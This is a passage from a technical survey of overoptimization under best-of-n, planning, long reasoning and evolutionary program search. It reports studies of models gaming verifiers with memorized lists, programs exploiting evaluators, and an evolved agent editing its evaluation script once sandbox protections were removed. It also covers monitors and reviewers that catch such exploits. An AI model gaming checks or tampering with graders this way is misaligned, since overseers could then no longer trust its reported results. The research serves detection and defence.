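For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 answers per question, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats. The large model's score didn't fall at any n they tested with either cautious rule, but with the plain average it fell when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, all three rules beat the typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. They kept λ at 0.5 throughout, although the union bound rises from 2.45 to 5.0 standard errors over this range. A fixed λ may have been enough because they only needed the average true value not to fall, which is easier than making a margin hold for every candidate.

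In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it and barely lowered the large model's score. With a single reward model, preventing it required β = 0.2, which lowered the score much more. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models rose about 2.5-fold when training used their average score, but only about 20% when it used the variance penalty. Training on the average was therefore exploiting answers on which the models disagreed, and the variance penalty largely stopped this. These results don't show whether training moved toward errors that all five models shared.

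Coste and colleagues tested search and reinforcement learning separately. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy against a cautious ensemble and then used the same ensemble to search over the policy's answers, though a developer might well deploy that combination. It may be a harder test for the ensemble than either method alone, because the ensemble needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization in training, and that penalty doesn't cover the search.

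The closest evidence comes from two-stage training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tests the assumption that a model trained more conservatively on fixed data will be safer during later online training. It finds that more conservative models can instead exploit the reward more during that stage. Further training isn't the same as search, but the finding is a reason to test the final system even when its training was very cautious.

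Later work has mostly confirmed that shared errors are the main weakness. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used reward model ensembles both in reinforcement learning and to choose among sampled answers. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles like Coste and colleagues', whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because some errors appeared in every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy for the true reward, but that if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy for the biased average.

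Afrin and Shihab found little difference between cautious rules for combining judges' scores and a plain average. They tested five judges on 120 grade-school math problems, with 32 answers to each from a very small language model. At least one answer was correct for 36.7% of the problems, so a perfect judge would have reached that accuracy. Selecting by average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Selecting by lowest score and penalizing disagreement each gave 10.8%, but the difference was well within the noise. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model solved only about 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

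Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). As an alternative, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a single reward model that predicts a distribution of scores. Another alternative is to penalize answers whose features are unusual for the reward model, which raised best-of-512 accuracy on grade-school math from 71.5% to 81.1% in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026).

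### When a planner leaves the region of cautious training

Research on robot control has tested cautious training and search together. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent can't try anything new, so it learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior. It learns a policy and a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a situation. Cautious methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because value estimates for other actions are unreliable. A planner added at deployment can choose actions far from the recorded ones. It simulates many sequences of actions with a learned model of the environment, scores each by its predicted reward plus the value estimate for the situation at its end, and carries out the first action of the best one.

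Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, call the resulting mismatch "actor divergence", since the planner acts differently from the policy whose values the agent learned. In theory, planning should reduce the effect of value errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that picks the action with the highest value can lose up to 198 times the largest value error. Planning three steps ahead lowers that limit to 65 times, although errors in the environment model add to the loss. But the bound depends on the largest error in any situation, and cautious training can leave very large errors outside the recorded data.

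Their fix keeps the planner close to the trained policy. The planner draws candidate sequences from the policy and weights each by exp(estimated return/η). These weights give the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, with the trained policy as the reference and η in place of β. They compared this with a looser planner that gave the policy a weight of 5% when proposing actions, took the rest from its previous plan plus noise, and repeated the weighting five times instead of once. The table gives results for three simulated robots trained with critic regularized regression, a cautious learning method, on recorded data from half-trained controllers. Scores run from 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert.

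| Robot | Policy without planner | Loose planner | Planner close to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 65.7 | 15.0 | 85.8 |
| Walker | 70.0 | 6.0 | 79.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 41.1 | 3.1 | 41.5 |

Across twelve datasets and two cautious learning methods, the loose planner did worse than the policy alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. The constrained planner's gains may be somewhat inflated, because Sikchi and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each dataset. They also subtracted a pessimism margin based on disagreement between several environment models. This raised the constrained planner's score on the hopper from 78.6 to 85.8, a much smaller effect than keeping the planner close to the policy had.

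A cautious value function doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sikchi and colleagues avoided conservative Q-learning, a method that deliberately underestimates values, because the planner needs realistic estimates of future reward. Underestimates can change which plan the planner chooses, unless every value is too low by the same amount. But *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding values from conservative Q-learning to a planner generally improved its results, especially when it planned only a few steps ahead. Such values therefore have to be tested with a planner case by case.

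The same decline appears in simpler searches over single actions. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance rose and then fell as the system chose among more candidate actions. This is probably because the value function often overestimates actions unlike the recorded ones, and larger sets contain more of them.

Collecting new data doesn't automatically correct the mismatch. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied TD-MPC2, an algorithm in which a planner gathers new experience while the agent learns values for the policy it would follow without the planner. The value function overestimated that policy's true return by 15% on a simple hopping task and by 2,159% on a running task for a humanoid robot with 61 controls. The planner looks ahead and avoids many of the poor situations that the policy would reach on its own, so the agent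 never gathers the data that would correct its values there.

Lin and colleagues instead fixed this by training the policy to stay close to the planner's past actions. This more than doubled the average return on 14 humanoid tasks. In a check on two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner did nearly as well. The fix makes the value estimates more accurate where the planner goes, but because the policy follows the planner, it doesn't limit how far the system can move from its original behavior. Sikchi and colleagues' fix does limit how far the planner can move from the trained policy.

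Value estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner to evaluate the actions of a much stronger policy. This version greatly underestimated the actions' values and predicted almost the same value for every episode. A version trained with the planner made much smaller errors. A developer can detect estimates that are too high or too low by comparing them with actual returns in the situations that the planner reaches. Comparing them only on the trained policy's own behavior can miss the problem.

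### Impact penalties that search ignores

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, developed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The hope is that an agent that preserves this ability will also preserve whatever people turn out to care about. The penalty produced cautious behavior in small grid worlds, even when Turner chose the other goals at random, and in larger simulations based on Conway's Game of Life. No published test seems to have added search to an agent trained with such a penalty, so what follows relies mainly on calculations.

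The coding agent from the earlier example was trained with a penalty for changes to unrelated files. At deployment, the system draws 64 patches and returns the one with the highest task score, which doesn't include the penalty. Ambitious patches tend to fix more and also disturb more, so suppose that task score and side effects are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 64 patches scores 2.34 standard deviations above average. By the rule for correlated scorers given earlier, its side effects are 0.5 × 2.34 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations above the average for all patches. The share of returned patches with side effects more than 3 standard deviations above that average rises from 0.13% without the search to about 2% with it.

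A stronger penalty in training doesn't prevent this increase. With normal distributions, penalized training lowers the average side effects but leaves their correlation with the task score unchanged, so search adds the same 1.2 standard deviations to a lower starting point. If training had lowered side effects by 1 standard deviation, best-of-64 would more than undo that reduction.

The developer can put the penalty into the search score as well. If w is its weight, with both quantities measured in standard deviations, best-of-64 changes the average side effects by

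2.34 × (0.5 − w) / √(1 + w² − w)

At a penalty weight of w = 0.5, side effects stay at the trained agent's average, and the task score rises by 2.03 standard deviations instead of 2.34. With a smaller weight, search increases side effects even though its score includes a penalty for them. To check the weight, the developer can compare the side effects of selected and random patches on the same tasks.

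### Side effects that the penalty doesn't measure

Including the penalty in the search protects only against the side effects it measures. A patch might leave every unrelated file alone and still delete database records. Suppose these unmeasured side effects correlate at 0.3 with the task score and not at all with the measured side effects. Best-of-64 then raises them by 0.70 standard deviations if the search ignores the penalty, and by 0.81 if it includes the penalty with w = 0.5. The penalty removes the advantage of measured damage, so the remaining differences between patches, including unmeasured damage, have more influence on which patch is selected.

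Turner's penalty has a similar gap. It measures what the agent could still achieve, so it may not penalize harm to other people that leaves the agent's own options unchanged. A developer can look for such gaps by keeping one measure of side effects out of both training and search. For the coding agent, this could be a complete comparison of the machine and its databases before and after each patch. If the held-out measure rises as n grows while the side effects measured by the penalty stay flat, search is selecting patches with side effects that the penalty doesn't capture.

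### Impact penalties as filters

A developer can also use the measure of side effects as a filter, rejecting every plan above a threshold and returning the remaining plan with the highest task score. Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are harmful and the filter misses 2% of those, so 0.2% of all plans are harmful but pass. If harmful plans score higher because they take shortcuts, search returns a harmful plan whenever at least one of those sampled passes the filter. The probability is 0.2% with one sample, 1 − 0.998⁶⁴ = 12% with 64 samples, and 86% with 1,000.

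The filter still helps a great deal, because without it best-of-64 would almost always return a harmful plan. But the filter's error rate on random plans is a poor guide to how often search returns a harmful plan. This search compares all the passing plans and picks the one with the highest score, whereas retries stop at the first answer that passes.

Search with a filter can also reduce harm. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a robot controller that draws up to 64 candidate actions, keeps those that a learned filter classifies as safe, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. It stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated tasks at every number of draws tested. On the hopper task, going from 1 to 16 draws lowered the safety cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the return from 0.50 to 0.83. A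 few draws may include no safe action, and drawing more makes one more likely to appear. Unsafe actions that the filter wrongly passes become the main concern when safe options are already plentiful, or when unsafe ones have much higher estimated rewards.

Sikchi and colleagues used a stricter filter in a version of their planner for safety tasks. It judges each plan by the highest cost that any of several environment models predicts. If too few plans pass, the planner searches for low cost instead of high reward. The filter can catch an unsafe plan if at least one model predicts its high cost, but not if every model misses it. To find plans that all the models misjudge, a developer can have people inspect the highest-scoring plans that pass, since a larger search would return these.

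## Testing long reasoning and repeated program search

In best-of-n, no output can become more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw. Long reasoning has no comparable limit, and a developer can't tell from the transcript how many independent draws would have had the same effect. Program search over many rounds has the same problem, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. In both cases, the developer has to run the system at its deployment settings and count the failures.

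### What a training penalty covers

Suppose a model writes about 4,000 tokens per question during training, and a KL penalty on the whole transcript keeps its divergence at 8 nats, an average of 0.002 nats per token. The developer then lets it write 32,000 tokens at deployment. If each token adds as much divergence as before, the chain rule gives a total of 64 nats. The actual total could be higher or lower, because training never sampled the later tokens.

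A high total doesn't necessarily indicate danger. If the reference policy would write more than 10,000 tokens only once in a thousand answers, a model that always does so adds at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whatever it writes. Users mostly care about the final answer, and the answers may diverge much less than the transcripts, because grouping all transcripts that end in the same answer can't increase the divergence. But calculating the divergence for answers alone is impractical, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to each answer.

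Some reasoning models have no penalty to begin with, as Lambert's textbook notes. Where the code does include one, it may not work as intended. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined how training software turns the penalty into changes to the model's weights. A change in the weights affects the average log ratio in two ways. It changes the log ratio of each sampled output, and it changes how often the model samples that output. Software that adds the sampled log ratio directly to the training loss accounts only for the change in the log ratio. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, that part averages

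sum over y of π(y) × ∇log π(y) = sum over y of ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

On average, then, the penalty has no effect at any β, but it still adds noise. When Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters this way, training became unstable at several values of β. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as the procedure described at the start does, gives the correct gradient.

GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses a different estimate of the divergence. For each token, it computes s − 1 − log s, where s = π_ref/π. This also averages to the KL divergence, because s averages 1 under π. But GRPO puts the estimate in the loss, which again leaves out part of the gradient. For a single token, the remaining part averages

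−(sum over y of π_ref(y) × ∇log π(y))

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the direction of the usual divergence and is much less sensitive to rare harms. In the earlier example, a policy produces a one-in-a-billion harm in 41.8% of its answers and otherwise matches the reference policy. Its usual divergence is 8 nats, but if we treat the answer as a single choice, its reverse divergence is only −log(1 − 0.418), or 0.54 nats. A penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) mainly discourages the policy from abandoning outputs that the reference policy favors.

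In Shah and colleagues' experiments, training was stable with GRPO's version of the penalty, but the version with the correct gradient gave better results, including on subjects outside the training data. The researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so the results may not hold for long reasoning. Both estimates measure the usual divergence correctly on average, so a developer can trust the logged figure even if the penalty isn't limiting the divergence.

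### Shortcuts at higher effort

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) measured how reasoning effort affects models' use of shortcuts on a logic task. Each problem describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A checker tests whether the rule gives every listed train the right label. A model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains, but such a list is useless for labeling new trains.

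To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave their properties unchanged, and check the same output again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The test needs only the final output, so it works on commercial models that hide their reasoning.

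Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 problems, divided into four tiers of difficulty. The table shows the results for gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable effort.

| Effort | Average tokens per problem | Real rules, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| Medium | 4,900 | 23% | 7% | 32 |
| High | 13,100 | 44% | 24% | 84 |

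(The high-effort counts for the separate tiers add up to 83, not 84.)

More effort produced more real rules as well as more shortcuts. Over all 1,000 problems, going from low to high effort added about 250 real rules, or three for each added shortcut. In the hardest tier, it added only about 1.5 real rules per added shortcut. Of the outputs in that tier that passed the original checker, 35% were shortcuts at high effort, compared with none at low effort.

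The model also became more likely to use a shortcut when it had no real rule. Among the hardest problems it failed to solve properly, the share with a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to 9% at medium and 42% at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of the extra computation to find ways to pass. It may instead look for a real rule first and fall back on a list if it has enough tokens left. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the model's reasoning is hidden.

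The counts also give a rough lower bound on the strength of selection. At low effort, there were no shortcuts in 250 hard problems, so the shortcut rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. At high effort the rate was 23.6%, about 20 times that upper bound. Best-of-n on the low-effort outputs would therefore need at least about 20 draws to have the same effect, and possibly far more.

### Which models take shortcuts

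None of the eight models without reinforcement learning on checkable answers produced a shortcut, although Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Among the models with such training, GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts and the smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368. In the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano passed the original check on 77% of problems but found a real rule for only 3%.

Two versions of the open model OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts despite this kind of training. They wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, more than gpt-5-mini at high effort. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13 shortcuts. Token count therefore doesn't predict shortcuts across models, so a developer has to compare effort settings within the model they will deploy.

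To test whether the checker can cause shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the renamed check, with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the original check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its original score then kept rising while its renamed score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that training with a flawed checker can cause the shortcut. But the experiment didn't vary effort, so it doesn't explain why longer reasoning makes shortcuts more common.

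The renaming test can miss shortcuts. A model could identify each eastbound train by its properties, using a rule like "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with three wheels, or a long blue car with a flat roof", and so on for every train. This rule still lists the eastbound trains one by one, but it passes after renaming because it contains no names. The small gap in the second training run therefore doesn't prove that the model learned general rules. A developer could check whether it did by applying the output to new trains whose labels follow the intended rule.

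The same approach works for other tasks. The developer changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the variable names or test inputs in a programming problem, and checks whether the output still passes. The test should include hard problems and every effort setting available to users. On the easier half of the train problems, gpt-5-mini produced at most one shortcut at any setting, so a test with only easy problems would have missed the effect. Detecting small changes also requires large samples, with about 760 problems per setting needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference between shortcut rates of 1% and 3%.

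### Signals inside the model

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for related changes inside models. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data containing from 0 to 100% examples of reward hacking, in which an answer exploits a flawed score, with ordinary instructions making up the rest. They then trained a classifier to tell the 0% and 100% versions apart by their internal activations, and applied it to the models in between. For versions trained on some reward-hacking data, the classifier agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.76 and 0.96.

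Wilhelm and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. In the Llama and Falcon models with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, reasoning strengthened the reward-hacking signal. In the Qwen models, the effect was weaker or reversed. Reasoning made less difference at 50% and 90%, where the signal was already strong. In models without reward-hacking data, the signal stayed low at every length. Reasoning thus seems to amplify an existing tendency in some models.

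The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that covers only the end of the reasoning would work poorly for Llama.

This is weaker evidence than Helff and colleagues' counts. The classifier learned to tell two training sets apart, so it may partly detect differences in style, and a stronger signal doesn't always mean worse answers. The reasoning was also short by current standards. Neither study tested whether effort changes how well a model follows safety rules or resists manipulation, so a developer needs to test these separately. The large gains in real rules are a reason to expect that longer reasoning sometimes helps.

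### Program search builds on its own results

In repeated program search, a fixed model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the best programs become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one example. As with best-of-n, the training divergence stays the same however long the search runs.

Suppose an exploit requires five edits in a fixed order, and the model has a 1% chance of making the next one in each attempt. The chance of making all five in a single attempt is about one in ten billion, and best-of-500 could raise that to at most one in 20 million. But if each edit raises the score, a search that keeps each edit and continues from there has a 56% chance of making all five within 500 attempts.

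The number of programs is also a poor guide to how strongly a search optimizes. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared two systems on the problem of fitting 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Both systems used gpt-5.2-codex and 40 million tokens. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, requested each program in a single call. It generated 1,510 programs, and the best scored 2.541. In the paper's own system, Vesper, the model worked as a coding agent that could test and correct each program before submitting it. Vesper generated 452 programs and reached 2.636, slightly above AlphaEvolve's published result. Much of Vesper's selection took place within each attempt, so a count of finished programs doesn't include it.

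### How programs exploit their evaluators

Without a check for exploits, Vesper's highest scores exceeded ten billion, which is impossible. The circles' areas can add up to at most 1, the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size. The sum for 26 circles therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 before reporting results from these runs, but this cutoff would miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

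An exploit can also dominate the search. Vesper maintains five populations of at most five programs each, and 70% of the time it picks a parent from the top fifth of a population. In a population of five, that is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score would become the parent of about 70% of the new programs in its population. Every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the best ones to neighboring populations, which could spread the exploit.

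AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but its programs can still get undeserved scores through the data they return. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. In one case, a program created a new type of list and redefined its length, so an evaluator measuring that length would be running code from the program it was judging. Other programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Converting the output to plain numbers before scoring would block such exploits.

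The mathematicians found such exploits mainly by looking at score charts and pictures of the mathematical objects that the programs produced, because a run can generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Before a run, a second AI agent checked the setup for known weaknesses, and the user tested it on a small scale. Exploits were still common, and users often started with a short run, closed any loopholes they found and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many exploits each check caught, so it is unclear from their study which check works best.

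An exploit can also be a simple mistake that scores well. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that select which parts of a language model's working memory to discard when it reads a long text. Each program was allowed to keep only a fixed number of entries, and its score depended on how well the model then performed. In one run, the search deleted the code that cut the entries down to this limit. The resulting program kept every entry and scored highly because the model had lost no information.

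Poudel and colleagues responded by making the evaluator check the output before scoring it. The evaluator rejects any program that doesn't return exactly the permitted number of distinct, valid entries. For programs that keep whole blocks of entries, the check doesn't require an exact number, so it relies on the block-selection code to stay within the limit.

The most misleading result came from *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which searched for better coding agents by evolving the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model. The agent had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects so that the code passed functional tests and blocked a known attack. In one version of the search, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any change that didn't lower the functional pass rate.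 On the 30 tasks used in the search, the winning harness scored 100% on function and security together, up from 46.7% for the original harness.

Yu and colleagues then read the winner's transcripts and found that the code wasn't secure. The harness hadn't tampered with the grader, but the security test was an incomplete measure of security. Two protections blocked tampering. The search ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the grading files after every change. When Yu and colleagues removed these protections in another test, the agent edited the evaluation script and again scored 100% on everything.

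### Held-out tasks

Even without an exploit, the winner's score on the search tasks tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose 15 harnesses each have a 50% chance of solving any task. On 30 tasks, their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the highest score averages 66%. The extra 16 points are luck, so the winner would average 50% on new tasks.

Yu and colleagues measured this kind of loss by testing evolved harnesses on 30 held-out tasks with different types of bugs. The table shows the gain in security over the original harness, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Meta-harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine are earlier methods for evolving agents.

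| Search method | Gain on search tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-harness, function only | 3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-harness, security only | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Meta-harness, both goals | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both goals | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness, both goals | 36.6 | 20.0 |

One task is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences in the last column mean little. Luck could also explain part of the losses. But Yu and colleagues found a more direct cause when they read the harnesses from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The search had written the types of bugs in its own tasks into the code. One harness assumed that every task involved the same memory error in the same text-decoding code.

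Held-out tasks should differ from the search tasks in the same ways that deployment tasks will. One of Poudel and colleagues' early programs performed well when it had to discard 12% of the memory, the setting used in the search. It scored about 20 points below existing methods at 25%, and about 40 points below at 83%. Testing it on new texts at the 12% setting wouldn't have revealed this drop.

Developers also have to choose a harness without using the held-out tasks. If they compare 15 harnesses on those tasks and keep the best, luck inflates that score too. Yu and colleagues used only the search tasks to pick the harness to deploy.

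Held-out tasks also don't reveal a flaw in the evaluator if the same evaluator grades them. A program that redefines the length of a list, for example, will score just as well on the new problems. Catching this requires a different test or a reviewer who looks at the program or its output.

### Second reviewers

Vesper can have a second agent review each program and remove suspected exploits before they become parents for new programs. When gpt-5.2-codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of them, or 16.6% when the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs written by the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often.

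This conclusion rests on only two models and one problem, with two runs per condition. The reviewer was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, so it may have missed exploits in programs written by the same model. However, the weaker model also produced no impossible scores when the reviewer was off, which suggests that it did exploit the evaluator less. The review didn't improve the best valid result. With gpt-5.2-codex and no database, the best score was 2.63599 both with the reviewer and with a simple cutoff applied afterwards.

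Ishibashi and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewer was right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) did so for a similar task. An automatic judge had to detect when a model answered hard science questions by guessing or trial and error instead of a valid derivation. Experts with PhDs found such shortcuts in 35% of the 300 solutions they labeled. The judge caught 61% of these, ranging from 76% in mathematics to 44% in chemistry.

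The judge flagged 32% of the solutions, which is close to the experts' figure only because false alarms made up for most of the misses. If the judge caught 61% of the shortcuts, its correct flags covered about 21.5% of all solutions, so about a third of its flags were wrong. A developer who compared only the totals would greatly overestimate the judge's accuracy.

Across frontier models, Ren and colleagues' judge flagged shortcuts in between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that had received credit. They call these figures lower bounds because the judge misses many shortcuts, but its false alarms push the figures up. Shortcuts can also be harmless. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and it tested numbers near the product's sixth root. The experts objected only to the method, since the answer was correct and easy to verify.

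Ren and colleagues also told a model to avoid shortcuts and to decline to answer if it couldn't give a valid derivation. On a set of hard math problems, this lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts, according to the judge, fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Among correct answers, the share with shortcuts fell from 19% to 6%. The instruction therefore removed most of the shortcuts that the judge could detect, but it also somewhat reduced the number of problems the model solved properly.

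A reviewer's misses accumulate over a long search, like those of the side-effect filter described earlier. Suppose a search produces 26 exploits, about as many as the reviewer flagged in Vesper's run without the database. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, at least one gets through 94% of the time.

A developer can estimate a reviewer's miss rate by planting flaws. Yu and colleagues designed such a test for a language model that looks for signs of overfitting in each change to a harness. They add one known flaw to a copy of each real change and compare the reviewer's verdicts on the two versions. Some flaws are obvious, such as special code for a named task, and others are subtle, such as a rule of thumb that holds only for the search tasks. To measure false alarms, the test also includes useful changes that look suspicious.

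The reviewer in this design sees the change and a short statement of the problem it is meant to fix, but not the failed runs behind it. Yu and colleagues withhold the runs because a reviewer that sees a real failure can justify almost any change that addresses it. Planted flaws measure only how well the reviewer detects problems that someone has already thought of. To find other problems, a person still has to read what the highest-scoring programs produce, which is how Yu and colleagues found the insecure code behind the perfect score.

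## Limiting the search

The simplest way to limit best-of-n is to cap n. To choose the cap, a developer needs to know the n at which the true value of the returned answers stops rising. The proxy score doesn't show this because it keeps rising. The developer can measure that n directly, using answers whose true value is known, or change the selection rule so that extra draws do less harm. Both approaches start from the policy the search draws from, called the sampled policy here, which can be the reference policy or a trained one.

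### Where more search starts to hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe each answer by its position u in the proxy ranking, as in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n. If v(u) is the average true value of answers at position u, the average true value under best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ v(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the position of the returned answer approaches 1, so f(n) approaches the true value of the highest-scoring answers. If those answers are worse than what a moderate search returns, f(n) must eventually fall.

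Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves, according to how true value changes with rank at the two ends of the ranking.

| Average true value as search gets stronger | Among the lowest-ranked answers | Among the highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | true value rises with rank | true value rises with rank |
| Rises, then falls | rises | falls |
| Falls, then rises | falls | rises |
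| Falls from the start | falls | falls |

The last column determines what happens at large n. The middle column is a less reliable guide to the start of the search, because the search begins with a single random draw, which can have any rank. The covariance between true value and rank is a better test, because going from one draw to two changes the average true value by exactly twice that covariance. If the covariance is negative, even best-of-2 lowers the average true value.

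Their theorem states that the curve changes direction at most once for any true value within a fixed range, but this also requires that true value itself change direction at most once as rank rises. To see what can happen otherwise, suppose an answer is good if it ranks between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which rises from 20% for one draw to 43% for 5, falls to 5% for 45, and rises again to 95% for 3,000. A developer who has seen one peak therefore can't be sure of the curve's shape beyond the values of n tested.

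Khalaf and colleagues also give an example with a single peak. True value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that the best answers have a value of 1. It rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The average under best-of-n is proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

which peaks where n² = 12 × 13, or at n ≈ 12.5. The average true value is 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13, 0.37 for 64 and 0.03 for 1,000. Values of n on either side of the peak can give the same result. Both n = 6 and n = 26 give 0.60, but 26 draws can make a rare harm more than four times as likely as 6 draws can. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore choose a smaller n.

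### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the peak from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true value. The true values can come from people, or from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer in deployment. If the stronger model shares the proxy's mistakes, the estimated peak will probably be too high.

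The developer first replaces each proxy score with its position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. For best-of-n, the slope of the average true value is

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ v(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du

HedgeTune approximates this integral with a sum over the labeled answers, uses a standard numerical method to find the n that makes the sum zero, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The factor (1 + n log u) is positive for positions above e^(−1/n) and negative below. At n = 12 the boundary is 0.92, so a slightly larger n moves probability from the lower 92% of answers to the top 8%. At the peak, the true value gained from the top answers equals the true value lost from the rest.

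A slope of zero can also mark a low point, as at n = 45 in the example with two good ranges, so it is safer to plot the whole curve, using the exact method for pools of answers described earlier. The labels also have to cover enough high-scoring answers. Under best-of-64, 96% of returned answers come from the top 5% of the ranking, so if 1,000 answers are chosen at random for labeling, only about 50 of the labels help much in estimating what happens at n = 64. Labeling more of the high-scoring answers, and weighting them to correct for the oversampling, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

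Khalaf and colleagues tested the procedure on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after deliberately reversing the proxy's ranking of the top answers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned selection improved the result by about 10% over plain best-of-n from about 50 draws. In data from Coste and colleagues' experiments, tuning found a setting near the maximum true value in cases where that value declined. If a proxy score were wrong throughout, the best setting would be no search.

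### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's proxy score. With a very small β it is the same as best-of-n, and with a very large β it picks at random. As n grows, the output distribution approaches the solution of the KL-penalized training problem with the same β and the sampled policy as the reference. The developer can therefore limit the search through β and use as many draws as the budget allows.

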